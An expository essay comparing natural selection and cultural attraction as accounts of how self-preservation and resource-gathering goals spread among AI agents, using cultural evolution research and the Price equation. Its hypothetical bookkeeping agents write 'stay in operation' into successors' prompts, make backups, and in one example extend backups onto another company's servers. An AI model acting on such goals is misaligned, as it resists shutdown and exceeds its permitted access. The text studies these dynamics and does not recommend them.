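# Cultural attraction and natural selection as explanations of the goals found in populations of AI agents

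## What are the two explanations, and what do they try to explain?

Natural selection and cultural attraction are two explanations of how a trait becomes common in a population and stays common. In natural selection, which comes from biology, a trait spreads because its holders leave more descendants than others do, and the descendants inherit it. Cultural attraction comes from anthropology, and Dan Sperber first outlined it in 1996, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It holds that folktales, recipes and techniques keep a recognisable form, even though people alter them every time they pass them on, because the alterations tend in the same direction. Both explanations might apply to AI agents, since software can copy itself and can also write the instructions for its own successor. The trait to explain is then a goal, such as staying in operation or gathering resources,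 that becomes common among agents nobody designed to have it.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions over many steps. Today it is usually a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, read files and send messages. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Before its task, the model receives a system prompt, a text mostly in ordinary language that sets out its role and instructions. Many agents also keep notes as a memory. In self-modification, an agent changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights.

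A goal here is an aim that an agent states or that an observer infers from its behaviour. Neither explanation depends on whether the agent actually wants what it appears to aim for. The stated and inferred goals can differ, as when a prompt contains a line about staying online that never affects what the agent does. A population's goal distribution is the share of its agents that hold each goal at a given time.

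### One population, told twice

Suppose a company runs 1,000 bookkeeping agents, all on the same model. At the end of each week, successors replace all the agents. In the first week, the instructions of 100 agents include some version of "stay in operation". Ten handovers later, about 860 agents have such an instruction, though nobody at the company asked for it.

Here is the history as selection. Agents with the goal make backups and restart themselves after a crash, so they leave one and a half copies on average for every one that an ordinary agent leaves. Each copy receives its predecessor's prompt word for word. The company has room for only 1,000 agents, so the ordinary ones lose places. Biologists have a simple model for this situation, the replicator dynamics. If p is the share of agents with the goal, and w₁ and w₀ are the average numbers of copies left by agents with and without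 it, the share after one handover is

p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

With p = 0.1, w₁ = 1.5 and w₀ = 1, the share of agents with the goal rises from 10% to 14% in the first week and reaches 86% after ten weeks. The share rises only because the lines that had the goal from the start have multiplied, since no line has gained or lost it.

Attraction can produce the same rise. Here every agent leaves exactly one successor, so having the goal doesn't give an agent more successors. The retiring agent writes new instructions for its successor, drawing on its notes and on whatever seems useful for the job. Agents that have the goal include it again. Of those that lack it, 17% add something like it, perhaps because a bookkeeper that is offline at the end of the month misses its deadlines. The share without the goal therefore shrinks by 17% a week, from 90% to 14% after ten weeks, which again leaves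 86% with it.

The numbers are arbitrary, chosen so that both histories end with the same count. Someone who looked at the company only in the last week could not tell which history had taken place. But if no agent had held the goal at the start, exact copying would have kept the count at zero, while rewriting would have produced about 170 cases in the first week. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2014) distinguishes two kinds of explanation in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology. An origin explanation accounts for why a population contains a variant at all, while a distribution explanation takes the variants as given and accounts for how common each one is. Almost everyone agrees that selection can explain distributions. Its part in explaining origins is disputed because selection can only sort variants that already exist, though Godfrey-Smith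 does not accept that it has no part. Rewriting that consistently favours the goal can clearly explain both, since it introduces the goal and then keeps adding cases.

Biology has an older, similar contrast. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* (2025) describes a transformational theory as one in which a population changes because each member goes through the same gradual change, and says that every theory of change before Darwin had this form. In a variational theory, a population changes because its members differ and the proportions of each kind shift. Attraction is closer to the transformational picture, although the bookkeepers do not all change at the same time, because each line of agents has a certain probability of acquiring the goal at each handover.

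### What selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The first history of the bookkeepers meets all three. The second doesn't meet the condition of differential fitness, because every agent leaves one successor whatever its goal. The goal is therefore not selected for, however fast it spreads.

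Lewontin's conditions are deliberately loose. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Agents with a preference for backups would likewise become a larger share of the population even on servers with plenty of free space. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), however, treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of the populations in which natural selection takes its standard form. On that view, the company's limit of 1,000 places matters.

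A stricter account of heredity starts from the replicator. Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976 as a generalisation of the gene and later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists the three properties he gave it as longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. A file of model weights has all three to a degree few genes could match. Dawkins thought that evolution by natural selection required replicators, but Lewontin's conditions require only some resemblance between parent and offspring. The encyclopedia gives the example of a population in which small individuals have three offspring each and large ones have four. The heritability of size is only 0.2, where 1 would mean that differences between parents reappear in full, on average, in their offspring, but selection for size still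 affects the next generation's average.

Many cases meet Lewontin's conditions to some extent, and *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) arranges them along a spectrum. A Darwinian population is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. In a paradigm case, inheritance is reliable, differences in reproductive success depend on the individuals' own features, and small changes in a trait bring small changes in success. In a marginal case, one or more of these conditions holds only weakly. A tune that spreads because a record company has good distribution meets the second condition only weakly, as would an AI agent that multiplies because its vendor has a good sales team.

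The two histories of the bookkeepers differ in how reliably instructions are inherited. Word-for-word copying keeps a population close to the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, while composing new instructions from many notes moves it away. Godfrey-Smith says of human culture that the Darwinian pattern disappears once people combine too many sources of information and handle them too intelligently. If the same holds for agents, the more thought an agent puts into its successor's instructions, the less its population will behave like one under selection.

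### Why these goals in particular

A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, that would help with many different final goals. The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracted them. His standard example, from a conference talk whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it judges its actions by the chess that results, it has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence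 thesis, and limited it by saying that such goals are likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, rather than for all of them. His list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving cognition and technology, and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people today, although nobody has a drive to do it.

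Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about what a single capable agent would have reason to do, not how common a goal becomes in a population. The same reasoning could make a goal more common through either process. An agent that sees that staying in operation is useful may protect itself, last longer and leave more copies, which is selection. Or it may write that goal into its successor's instructions, which is cultural attraction, a bias in how instructions are rewritten. Omohundro came near to this distinction in his talk. He said that evolution and markets can correct only weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a system that examines its own design would consider every weakness it might have. If he is right, an agent with foresight could build in a goal before competition began to reward it.

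Copying also makes the goal "stay in operation" less definite. Bostrom noted that software agents that can copy themselves exactly need not care much about any particular running instance, and that the continuation of their goals might be a key part of survival for them. The goal could therefore mean "keep this process running" or "keep something with these aims running". A bookkeeper with the second aim could still retire every Friday. Anyone who counts the bookkeepers with the goal has to decide whether to count both kinds.

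### The question

Two processes may make a convergent instrumental goal common in a population of self-copying agents. Under natural selection, agents with the goal are copied more often than agents without it. Under cultural attraction, agents rebuild their goals at each handover and tend to shift towards this one. Both can operate at once, so the question is how much of the goal's frequency comes from each. The familiar argument that competition will make AI systems selfish considers only copying, and it may be right about some populations and wrong about others.

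The answer will often be a mixture of the two, and they can have opposite effects. Godfrey-Smith gives the case of a species in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but the offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, so the average height stays the same. Something similar could happen with the bookkeepers. Suppose half of them hold the goal and leave 1.5 copies for every copy the others leave. Copying alone would raise the share with the goal to 60%. If one in six of the holders' successors loses the goal in the rewriting, the share returns to 50%, and an outside observer would see no change.

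A single disposition can also lead to both selection and attraction, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a folktale that people remember more easily in some versions than in others. A teller who has heard several versions may select the most memorable one to copy. A teller may also construct their own version, in which case attraction occurs because memory pushes it towards the memorable form, whichever versions they heard. Both could well happen in the same village. Similarly, an agent with access to several old prompts could choose the one that mentions staying in operation, or add that line without being asked.

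Natural selection applies to AI agents more directly than cultural attraction does. Lewontin wrote that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and a population of programs fits that description as it stands. Attraction theory is about human culture. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Nicolas Claidière, Thomas Scott-Phillips and Dan Sperber (2014) build their case on word meanings, colour terms and folktales, and they trace attraction to the properties of the people who carry a culture and of their environment. No published work appears to apply the theory in full to the goals of AI agents. The natural way to adapt it would be to replace human memory and perception with the dispositions that training leaves in a model's weights, and the human environment with the agent's tools and tasks. This adaptation is an inference, and evidence about humans does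 not show that the theory holds for AI agents. People's shared colour vision helps to keep the meaning of "red" steady across generations, but that is no reason to expect a language model to lean towards "stay in operation" when it writes instructions for another model.

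## How can a trait stay stable when nobody copies it faithfully?

Copying errors add up quickly. If each person who retells a story keeps each detail nine times out of ten, only about 12% of the details survive twenty retellings. Folktales nevertheless stay recognisable for generations. One possible explanation is that people copy more accurately than in this example. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* calls this the copying account, in which learners reproduce what they observe so faithfully that the tradition stays the same. In cultural attraction theory, the changes themselves keep the trait stable.

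### Preserving and constructing

Claidière and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student taking notes writes it correctly because she knows how to spell it. If she had copied it letter by letter, her notes would have contained the mistake, and anyone who copied them the same way would have passed it on, like a mutation in a gene. Transmission is preservative to the extent that it keeps what the receiver saw or heard, and constructive to the extent that the receiver supplies something else, such as a knowledge of English spelling. Reconstruction means producing a trait afresh from partial evidence and one's own dispositions.

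Most human transmission combines copying and reconstruction, and the balance depends partly on what the receiver wants. A child who wants to tie her shoes does best to imitate the knot exactly, since she is unlikely to invent one that holds. An experienced cook who picks up a new recipe will adapt it to his own taste from the start. Both keep a tradition going without trying to.

The balance can also differ between two parts of the same trait. A child learning the word "dog" can imitate the sound she hears, but she has to infer the meaning. When somebody says "what a nice dog!" about a terrier, she uses this little evidence and a lot of background knowledge to work out that the word covers other breeds but not cats.

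In some cases, another person's behaviour does little more than prompt something the observer was already disposed to do. People who start laughing because others are laughing, for example, already knew how to laugh. Claidière and colleagues say that the first laugh acts here as a trigger rather than as a model, which would show the observer what to do. (They add that addictions can spread in both ways at once.) When one person only triggers another, the two behave alike because they already had the same disposition, whereas someone who follows a model gets the form of the behaviour from the model.

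A trait that people reconstruct rather than copy stays stable only if their reconstructions lean towards the same form, which the theory calls an attractor. If all receivers rebuilt the trait in their own way, the versions would scatter, perhaps faster than careless copies would. The word "red", for example, has no sharp boundary, but every speaker has some shade in mind as the best example of it. Colour vision makes certain shades stand out, and a child learning the word may settle on one of these even if the samples they heard called red lay some way off. Children therefore don't simply adopt the first sample or average them all. Since colour vision varies little between people, children who have seen different samples end up with nearly the same red. Perception doesn't favour particular shades of "crimson" or "indigo" in this way, and people's ideas of them vary more, though a familiar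 object such as indigo-dyed cloth sometimes keeps the meaning more consistent.

The anthropologist Olivier Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares unfaithful transmission to a defective photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone copies a note, then copies the copy, and so on, they will end up with a black sheet of paper. From then on the machine appears to work perfectly, because a copy of a black sheet is another black sheet. Accurate transmission of an old tradition is therefore weak evidence that people copy accurately, because the tradition may already have reached the form people would have given it anyway. A better test is to give them something else to transmit. Morin says that the same memory processes that preserve one legend almost perfectly can badly distort another that suits them less.

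He also distinguishes attraction from mere distortion. Random changes push a trait in no particular direction, and the theory does not specify how much random noise there is. Processes other than attraction can also protect a trait from noise. Learners can average over several people, all copy the same few people, or meet the trait so often that a single bad copy does no harm. Claidière and colleagues point out that averaging and copying the same people cancel errors without favouring any particular content. An experiment can test for attraction because it should bring populations with different starting points to the same place, while a population that relied only on those two processes should stay roughly where it began.

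### Factors of attraction

Calling a form an attractor only describes where versions of a trait cluster. The clustering must be explained by factors of attraction, the causes that bias changes toward that form. Sperber divided these into psychological and ecological factors in his 1996 book, *Explaining Culture*. Psychological factors are features of the people who carry the trait, such as colour vision, memory or the sounds of their native language. Ecological factors are features of their surroundings. According to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, people often overlook ecological factors and speak of "cognitive attractors", a habit that some of the theory's supporters have encouraged.

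Dry stone walling, the building of walls without mortar, shows how physical surroundings can help keep a technique stable. Every stone has a different shape, so an apprentice can't learn the craft just by repeating a master's movements. Gravity and the shapes of the stones limit which walls will stand, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives both as reasons why the technique is so stable and widespread. Gravity is the same everywhere, but the local stone may be granite or limestone, which helps explain why techniques differ between places.

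Psychological and ecological factors often act on the same trait. Besides colour vision, the encyclopedia lists ultraviolet light and nearby large bodies of water among the things that may affect whether a language ends up with a separate word for blue or one word for blue and green. Other traditions can also be factors, and Claidière and colleagues mention shamanism and the taking of hallucinogens. Each can exist without the other, but the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers, and shamanism gives people a favourable way to interpret their hallucinations. An attractor can therefore move when the environment or the rest of the culture changes, even if people's minds work the same way as before.

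### Gaze in portraits

Portraits are one of the theory's best-known historical cases. Babies prefer faces that look straight at them, and adults keep the preference, although Morin stresses that it is neither systematic nor truly universal. If painters and their customers share it, portraits should drift towards sitters who look at the viewer wherever convention leaves the painter free to choose. Morin reported in 2013 that European portraits shifted this way during the Renaissance. Younger painters produced more portraits with a direct gaze than older ones did, and the prestige of famous painters did not prevent the shift.

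*Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* tested the finding with automated facial analysis of more than 2,000 digitised pictures. These included religious works, Japanese prints, and European portraits from the Renaissance and later. The analysis found the same shift towards a direct gaze in the Renaissance, but the trend reversed after 1600. In religious works, the figures increasingly looked away.

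A simple version of the theory has trouble explaining the reversal. People's response to eyes presumably did not change around 1600, so some other factor must have outweighed it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allows for attractors that appear, change and vanish over time. But unless someone can identify the factor that changed, and preferably find evidence for it outside the portraits, the theory could fit any trend. The portraits also don't show whether the shift towards a direct gaze came from attraction or from selection. Painters may have turned their sitters' eyes towards the viewer even when the portraits they imitated did not, or they may have preferred to imitate portraits that already had a direct gaze.

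### Chains of Bayesian learners

Experimenters can remove this ambiguity by arranging people in a chain, where each person learns from the one before and teaches the one after. Everyone has exactly one pupil, so no version can spread because its holders teach more people. Researchers call this iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically where such a chain ends up.

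The learners are Bayesian. Each begins with a prior, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before the learner sees any data. After seeing some data, the learner raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others, which gives the posterior. The learner then samples one hypothesis from the posterior to adopt and teach, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being chosen.

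Suppose that there are only two languages, A and B. All learners have a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and each hears one utterance from the teacher. Utterances are misleading 20% of the time: a teacher who speaks A produces one that points to A with probability 0.8 and one that points to B with probability 0.2, and the reverse holds for a teacher who speaks B. Bayes's rule gives the learner's posterior probability for A in the two cases:

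P(A | utterance points to A) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.903

P(A | utterance points to B) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.368

The chance that a learner ends up with A then depends on the teacher's language:

after an A-teacher: 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 ≈ 0.796

after a B-teacher: 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.475

If a large number of these chains all start with a teacher who speaks B, the share of chains with A is 48% after one handover, 63% after two and 68% after three, and it settles at 70%. If the first teachers all speak A instead, the share falls from 100% to 80%, then 73%, and also settles at 70%. The share ends up at the prior whichever language the first teachers speak.

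Individual chains keep switching between languages. Once A's share has reached 70%, about 14 chains in every 100 switch from A to B at each handover, and about 14 switch from B to A. More than a quarter of the pupils therefore end up with a different language from their teacher, yet the overall shares stay the same. With a bias of 0.7, B's share stays at 30% indefinitely, so the population never becomes unanimous.

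Griffiths and Kalish proved that the same thing happens with any number of hypotheses and almost any kind of data. Imagine that the teachers already hold the hypotheses in the proportions given by the prior. Their pupils will then see each possible set of data exactly as often as the prior would lead them to expect. Averaging the posterior over data that arrive with those frequencies gives back the prior:

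Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data d

The prior is therefore a distribution that learning leaves unchanged. A standard theorem shows that such chains approach it from any starting point if they can eventually get from every hypothesis to every other. Intuitively, this happens because the prior affects every handover, while the first teacher's data enter only once.

If utterances in the example were never misleading, every chain would keep its first language forever, whatever the prior. If they were misleading 1% of the time, the long-run share of A would still be 70%, but only about 27% of the chains that started with B would be using A after ten handovers. In this model, making transmission more accurate, short of perfect, slows the effect of the bias but doesn't change the long-run share.

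Griffiths and Kalish describe a prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. It need not be innate, or even a belief. It can reflect a limited working memory, experience in some other domain, or the general biases of a learning method.

The result depends on how the learners choose. If they always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the learners in the example follow the utterance, because one that points to A makes A more probable (0.903) and one that points to B makes B more probable (0.632). Utterances mislead them 20% of the time in either direction, so the long-run share of A is 50% and the prior has no effect. But if utterances mislead more than 30% of the time, a single utterance can never outweigh the prior, and every learner adopts A from then on. The same prior of 0.7 therefore leads to a long-run share of 70% with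 sampling, and of 50% or 100% without it, depending on how noisy the data are. Griffiths and Kalish expect learners who adopt the most probable hypothesis to generally favour hypotheses with high priors, but the final shares no longer measure the strength of the bias.

The model makes two further assumptions that are unrealistic for most cultures. The first is that each learner has only one teacher. When learners hear from several people, the outcome no longer simply mirrors the prior. The second is that it makes no difference what people are talking about. If the structure of the world affects what they say, it also affects the language they converge on, so ecological factors matter too.

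Chains of human learners have behaved much as the theory predicts. In one experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette learned how the height of one bar on a screen depended on the width of another. In each of 50 training rounds, a student saw a blue bar, guessed the matching height by moving a slider, and then saw the right answer. The student then did 50 test rounds without answers, half of them with new widths. These test responses became the "right answers" for the next student, who did not know where they came from. There were 32 chains of nine students. The first student learned a rising straight line in eight chains, a falling straight line in eight, a U-shaped curve in eight, and random pairs of numbers in eight.

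Earlier research had shown that people expect a rising straight line. Their first guesses follow one, and they need the least training to learn it. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at this rule, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. Three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

This is good evidence for attraction, because the researchers knew the bias in advance and the chains left no room for selection. The program also penalized wrong answers with a longer wait, so the drift did not come from students trying to be original. It is less clear whether the chains reached the students' prior or exaggerated it, as can happen when learners pick the most probable hypothesis. Nine generations and 32 chains are too few to tell. The task, which used coloured bars, is also far simpler than a religion or a recipe, but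 that makes it easy to repeat with other kinds of learner, including language models.

### How rare is copying?

In *Enquire within*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) disputes the assumption that faithful copying is unusual in human culture. She argues that researchers tend to define replication as whatever produces close resemblance, which means they can't use it to explain that resemblance. She proposes defining it by the mental process involved. Under her definition, learning is replication when a person picks up information from someone else quickly and involuntarily, and reconstruction when they do so slowly and deliberately.

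Replication is very common under this definition. People unintentionally mimic the gestures of those they talk to, even when this interferes with what they are trying to do. Someone who sees another person wince at an object can become afraid of it. Heyes, who works at an Oxford college and knows no Latin, found she could recite a Latin grace just from hearing it so often. She suspects that attraction theorists have overlooked such cases because they mostly study religious beliefs, folklore and fairy tales, which are passed on through language and require much interpretation.

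Heyes also agrees with the attraction theorists that replication usually has higher fidelity than reconstruction, and that replication doesn't depend on a mechanism that evolved genetically for passing on culture. She disagrees with them about how common replication is. If she is right, attraction theorists can't assume that a trait is reconstructed without checking how people learn it. Gestures, aversions and memorised formulas may well be mostly copies.

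The objection doesn't refute the mechanism or undermine the experiment with the bars, and Morin accepts that accurate copying happens. Heyes also counts automatic learning as replication, whereas attraction theory needs to rule out only widespread unbiased copying. A process can be automatic and still be biased. Colour vision, for example, works quickly and involuntarily, yet it pulls a child's idea of red away from the samples. A long list of automatic kinds of learning therefore doesn't show that unbiased copying is equally common.

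Heyes adds that copying a trait faithfully once, which she calls "one-shot fidelity", is not enough to keep it stable. The trait also needs "recurrent fidelity", which means that the learner keeps it unchanged through months or years of use until someone else learns it. Experience gives people plenty of reasons to change what they learned. Heyes's mother taught her that women from her part of Kent decorate their apple pies with pastry leaves of oak, ash and elm, and she has done so on every pie she has made. She attributes this to a superstitious fear that people might take her for a woman from the other side of the River Medway. Without that fear, she might have found a decoration that was quicker to make or looked better.

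## Is attraction a rival to selection, and how can the two be measured?

Human transmission mixes copying with reconstruction, so a model of cultural change must allow for both. Claidière and colleagues proposed the evolutionary causal matrix, a table whose rows and columns both list the types of item in a population. Each cell gives the average number of items of the column's type that one item of the row's type produces at the next step.

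Their main example is the Latin word "data", which English speakers pronounce in two ways. "Dar-ta" is closer to the Latin, while "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better. With invented numbers, the matrix looks like this:

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" now | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" now | 0.1 | 5 |

To find the next step's totals, multiply each row by the current number of utterances of that row's pronunciation, then add up the columns. Suppose one utterance in 1,000 is "day-ta" at first. The other 999 lead to 4,995 new utterances of "dar-ta" and 3,996 of "day-ta", so the share of "day-ta" rises to 44%. It reaches 61% and then 70% at the next two steps, and eventually levels off at 86%.

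Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, since both have a 5 on the diagonal. The other two cells differ because people who mostly hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", while the reverse seldom happens. "Dar-ta" survives only because a few people switch the other way.

If the two off-diagonal cells are zero, each type produces only its own kind. The diagonal numbers are then reproduction rates, and the matrix reduces to the replicator dynamics. The first history of the bookkeeping agents follows this formula, with 1.5 and 1 on the diagonal. In the second history, an agent with the goal produces one successor with the goal, while an agent without it produces on average 0.83 successors without the goal and 0.17 with it. Very small off-diagonal numbers represent mutations. Claidière and colleagues give a case with 4 and 5 on the diagonal and 0.001 in the other cells, where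 the type with 5 takes over and the other persists but stays rare.

The format can also describe patterns that look like neither copying nor conversion. If each item adds one of its own kind and removes a tenth of an item of the other kind, a majority of 60% grows to 62% at the next step and keeps growing, as it would among conformists. If each item adds that tenth instead of removing it, the majority shrinks to 58% and the two kinds end up equal. Claidière and colleagues compare this to a two-party system in which each party's success drives some voters to its opponent. In their matrix for a folktale, the diagonal contains only zeros, because memories of the tale produce tellings and tellings produce memories, but neither directly produces more of its own kind. They offered the matrix as an aid to intuition, not a finished model.

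### Is selection a kind of attraction?

When the off-diagonal cells are almost empty, the matrix describes ordinary selection. Claidière and colleagues therefore regard selection as a special case of attraction. They define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, so a selected trait is an attractor that becomes more common mostly by producing more of its own kind. The useful question is then how much of the attraction is due to selection, since it makes no sense to ask which of the two matters more.

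In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi object to what they call the extended concept of attraction, which covers every directional change in a culture, whatever the cause. They argue that the new word adds little, because standard theories of cultural evolution already had names and models for those changes. They prefer a narrow concept that covers only transformations during transmission. Retellings of Cinderella are an example, since each teller rebuilds the story. Baby names are closer to selection, because parents mostly choose from existing names without changing them.

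Acerbi and Mesoudi equate narrow attraction with guided variation, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled in 1985. In guided variation, people change a trait in a consistent direction, through trial and error or reasoning, and others then learn the changed version. Boyd and Richerson contrasted it with content bias, in which people compare the variants around them and adopt the one they like best without changing it. Content bias works like selection and needs variety, so it cannot change a population where everyone has the same variant, but guided variation can.

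Morin accepts much of this, including the view that the balance between selection and transformation differs from case to case. But he rejects equating attraction with guided variation, because Boyd and Richerson's model treats invention and mere copying as separate processes. His example is medieval scribes, many of whose errors began as attempts to restore what they took to be the right spelling or the original meaning. The scribes were probably often right, and then the same habit repaired the text, so one process produced both stability and change.

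Morin's objection matters more for explaining a change than for counting it. A census of agents' goals would give the same result whether a successor altered its instructions while reading them or a week later. But if his point applies to AI agents, the disposition that adds "stay in operation" to a prompt that never had the line would also restore it to a prompt that had lost it. A model that treats inventing and copying as separate stages would leave out that connection.

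The narrow process can stabilise a population without selection. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, call it convergent transformation and distinguish it from guided variation because it need not improve anything or involve insight. They simulated populations of 100 items, each a point in a square whose two dimensions could represent, for example, the length and width of an arrowhead. Each new item started from a randomly chosen old one. When the changes tended towards the centre of the square, the population became stable without selection or accurate copying. Even a weak tendency had more effect than accurate copying without selection, which contributed little.

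The real contrast is therefore between selection and biased transformation. The philosopher Tim Lewens, in *Cultural selection* (2024), rejects the broad definition for much the same reason as Acerbi and Mesoudi, and uses attraction to explain which variants a population is likely to produce. Biologists are interested in how bodies develop for a similar reason, because development makes some variations more likely than others and so affects which variations are available for selection.

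Lewens also describes a hybrid case. Suppose one ship's compass works better than another, and people who see it can more easily work out how to build it. It will spread without close copying, because people who see it keep reconstructing it. If people who know this design are also more likely to think of an even better one, its spread makes the next improvement more likely. Selection explains complex adaptations in a similar way, since it increases the number of individuals in which a further improvement could arise, but in this case attraction increases that number. Among AI agents, rewriting might make the instruction "keep backups" so common that one agent among thousands extends it to backups on another company's servers. Copying could then spread the extended version.

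### Four meanings of "attractor"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers had used it for four different tendencies:

- individuals transform variants in a patterned way
- variants cluster around a certain point
- a variant becomes relatively more frequent
- variants settle at an equilibrium

He uses a model of smoking that Claidière and Sperber published in 2007 to show that the four meanings of "attractor" can give different answers. Each member of a new generation picks an older smoker to learn from and reconstructs that person's habit, which can be anything from 0 to 30 cigarettes a day. The reconstruction tends to shift the number towards 5 or 25. If people choose whom to learn from at random, the population ends up clustered around those two numbers, which are attractors in all four senses. If people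 instead strongly prefer to learn from those who smoke ten a day, most of the population ends up at about ten. Ten is then an attractor in the last three senses, although nobody tends to change their habit to ten while learning it.

Buskell suspects that theorists overlooked the ambiguity because they mostly thought about cases where attraction was the only force. Only the first meaning helps separate attraction from selection, since selection can also make variants cluster, spread and settle.

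Even that meaning has unclear limits. Morin's examples include the Manchu haircut, a braid behind a shaved head, which the Qing dynasty imposed on its subjects on pain of death. This haircut could spread without anyone misremembering another hairstyle. Buskell classes the threat as a motivational factor, which influences the behaviours people choose to display from those they already know. Buskell distinguishes this from reconstructive learning, which affects what people learn in the first place.

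### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection part and a transformation part:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **z** is the value of the trait in one parent. For a goal, it can be 1 if an agent holds the goal and 0 if not.
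- **z̄** is the average of z, and **Δz̄** is the change in that average from one generation to the next. With ones and zeros, z̄ is simply the share of agents that hold the goal.
- **w** is the parent's fitness, the number of offspring or successors it leaves, and **w̄** is the average fitness.
- **Δz**, without the bar, is the difference between the average value among a parent's offspring and the parent's own value.
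- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if parents with higher values leave more offspring.
- **E(w · Δz)** is the average over all parents of fitness times transformation. A parent with many offspring has a larger effect on the next generation, so its Δz counts for more.

The derivation is short. The offspring of a parent with value z have an average value of z + Δz. The new population average weights each parent by its number of offspring, so it equals E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄. Multiplying by w̄ and subtracting w̄ · z̄ gives

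w̄ · Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄ · z̄] + E(w · Δz)

and the expression in square brackets is the covariance.

The bookkeepers whose copying advantage and losses cancelled out provide a check. When half of them hold the goal, the selection term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.125 and the transformation term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1/6) = −0.125, so the two sum to zero.

The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so no observation could refute it, and some critics consider it empty. They compare it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. He thinks the equation is valuable mainly because it defines selection. It cannot predict what a population will do next, because that depends on future values of w and Δz.

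The split is useful because different processes can produce the same trend. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows this with simulations of 1,000 singers in each of 20 generations, where each singer learned from five members of the previous generation. In one version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who reproduced the songs without bias. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, complicated songs brought prestige and attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed the prestige. The average song became simpler along almost the same curve in all three versions, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, had no effect in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

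Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes, which usually keeps the transformation term close to zero. Nettle argues that nobody can assume this about people, who have preferences and faulty memories and usually have some purpose other than copying.

Researchers have isolated the effects of transformation and selection in a few experiments. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas studied urban legends that varied in how disgusting they were. In one experiment, people read a story and retold it for the next person, so only transformation could act. In another, they chose which stories to read and pass on but could not alter them, so only selection could act. Disgusting material did better in both. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that the milder material disappeared under selection but not under transformation, which suggests that selection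 was stronger. The comparison is rough, because the strength of each effect depends on how many retellings or choices the experiment includes. Nettle puts more weight on the many chain experiments in which regular features of language and music emerge without selection. Those experiments show that transformation can be enough to produce such features, but not how much selection adds outside the laboratory.

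### What the equation leaves open

A transformation term above zero does not prove that an attractor exists, because the term, as Gardner describes it, covers everything that isn't selection. If a herd of deer finds better food and all the fawns grow up faster than their parents did, the term includes that change too.

An attractor can also be present when the term is zero. Once Morin's photocopier has produced a black sheet, each copy matches its original and Δz is zero, even though the machine's bias keeps the copies black. In a more deceptive case from Lewens, good bakers admire other good bakers, and bad bakers admire bad ones. Each baker is inspired by a hero to devise a recipe, which happens to match the hero's without being copied from it. If the good bakers' heroes have more admirers, the average cake improves, and all of the improvement counts as selection in the equation. Similarly,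 an agent that would have written "stay in operation" anyway would look as if it had inherited the line.

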